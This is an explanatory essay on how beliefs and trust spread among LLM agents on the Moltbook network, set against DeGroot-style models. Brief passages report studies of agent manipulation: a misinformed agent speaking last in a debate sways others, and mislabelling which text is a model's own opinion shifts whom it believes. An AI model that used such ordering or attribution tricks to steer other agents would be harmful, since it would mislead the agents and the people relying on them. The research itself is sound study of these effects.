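Golub and Jackson's theorem assumes fixed trust weights, but on Moltbook both the weights and the membership keep changing. Zerhoudi and colleagues identified six changes to the site's instructions in 40 days. After one change shortened the time between agents' visits, the share of posts that received any comment fell from 90% to 32%, because posts increased faster than comments. Of the agents with at least five actions, 92.7% had been inactive for more than two days when data collection ended, although some may have returned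 later.

The starting beliefs are unlikely to be independent. Agents built on the same model share its errors, and nobody knows which models most Moltbook agents run. Only 1.5% name one in their profile, and 89% of those name Claude. An owner with several agents may also give them the same beliefs. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that nearly all of the 106,916 accounts on the social network X that were linked to agents controlled only one each. But Ning Li cites the security company Wiz's finding that about 17,000 human accounts controlled 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each.

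Shared errors could matter much more here than unequal attention. The top 1% of Moltbook's roughly 120,000 authors received 43.5% of upvotes. Suppose influence were proportional to upvotes, and upvotes were divided equally within the top 1% and equally among everyone else. If agents' errors were independent, the network would be equivalent to about 6,300 independent agents. If the errors of every pair of agents had a correlation of 0.1, it would be equivalent to 10.

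No ordinary agent appears to dominate for long, but the site itself has unusual influence because so many agents follow its instructions. When it limited what new agents could do on their first day, their average number of actions fell by 88%. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents obeyed hard limits and checklist steps but largely ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts. These changes affected what agents did, but there is no evidence on whether the site's instructions could also change what agents believe about a factual claim.

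### Trust without a number

A DeGroot agent has an explicit weight for every source. On Moltbook, the nearest equivalent is the choice of whom to follow, and much of the remaining weight depends on what the feed shows. In simulations by Probine and colleagues, an agent's weight likewise depends on how often others see its posts. If one agent wrote five of the 25 posts in a feed, it supplies 20% of what the reader sees, whether or not it is reliable. If all five posts turn out to be false, the reader has no explicit weight to lower. It can unfollow the author or save a warning in its memory, but the ranking may keep showing the same author to everyone else.

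*Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) tests recommendation rankings on Moltbook data and reports finding no earlier study of how agents behave as readers of recommended content.

The order of messages also gives some of them extra weight. In debates run by Becker and colleagues, other agents adopted a misinformed agent's answer far more often when that agent spoke last. Changing the order in which software joins messages could therefore unintentionally shift trust from one agent to another.

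A model's own habits also affect whom it believes. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), researchers swapped the text labelled as an agent's own latest opinion with a disagreeing agent's message. They found that a message's influence depended on both the message's reasoning and who the model believed had written it. Changing this habit may require retraining the model or rewriting its instructions.

### Claims that face a test

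Some deployed agent systems do check claims. On AITRAP, a platform where agents explore problems together, an agent can register a claim about the network, stake something of value on it, and state in advance what would refute it. *How a Prediction Dies* (Lei and Lei, 2026) follows one claim about "bridges", contributions that link two problem areas. The claim was that most bridges would keep branching off from one line of work, as five of the first nine had done.

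The claim was untestable at first because it didn't define its terms. Three challenges from other agents led to an exact rule that the claim would fail if the share was below 50% at the first count with at least 20 bridges. On 25 October 2026 the count was 9 out of 79, or 11.4%. The claimant posted a refutation and gave up the stake.

The first version of the counting program reported 0 out of 79 because it compared a shortened identifier with full ones. The rules required the program to classify the nine original bridges correctly before anyone relied on it, and this check exposed the mistake.

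Lei and Lei describe a single case, and one of the two researchers belongs to the AITRAP project. The claim was unusually easy to settle because the platform's public records contained everything needed to count the bridges. The claim was corrected, but there is no sign that other agents gave the claimant more or less weight afterwards.

Software tests are a more familiar example. Suppose 60% of the code that agents submit is correct, and the tests pass all the correct code and 20% of the faulty code. The probability that passing code is correct is then 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2), or about 88%. The listener can use this result without an opinion about the author. If nine more agents run the same tests on the same code, their results add almost no information. Tests are also less useful if the agent that wrote them misunderstood the task in the same way as the agent that wrote the code.

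### What nobody has measured

No one seems to have published a measurement of the trust matrix of a live agent network, but researchers can measure something similar in the laboratory. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026), one model classifies an item, reads a disagreeing model's label and explanation, and then decides again. The influence score runs from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the largest possible shift in probability). Repeating this for every pair of models gives a table of how strongly each model influences the others, although its rows need not sum to 1 as the rows of a trust matrix do.

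No one appears to have measured whether agents on a live network hold more true beliefs after reading one another's posts. Researchers could choose claims already known to be true or false, randomly vary which posts agents see, and ask the agents for their beliefs before and after. The agents' responses would also show how strongly their errors correlate. Researchers would probably have to question the agents directly, with their owners' cooperation, because asking in public would probably not work. Li, Li and Zhou published 45 posts on Moltbook asking agents to recommend influential accounts or notable posts. Only 15 received any comments, and only one received valid recommendations.
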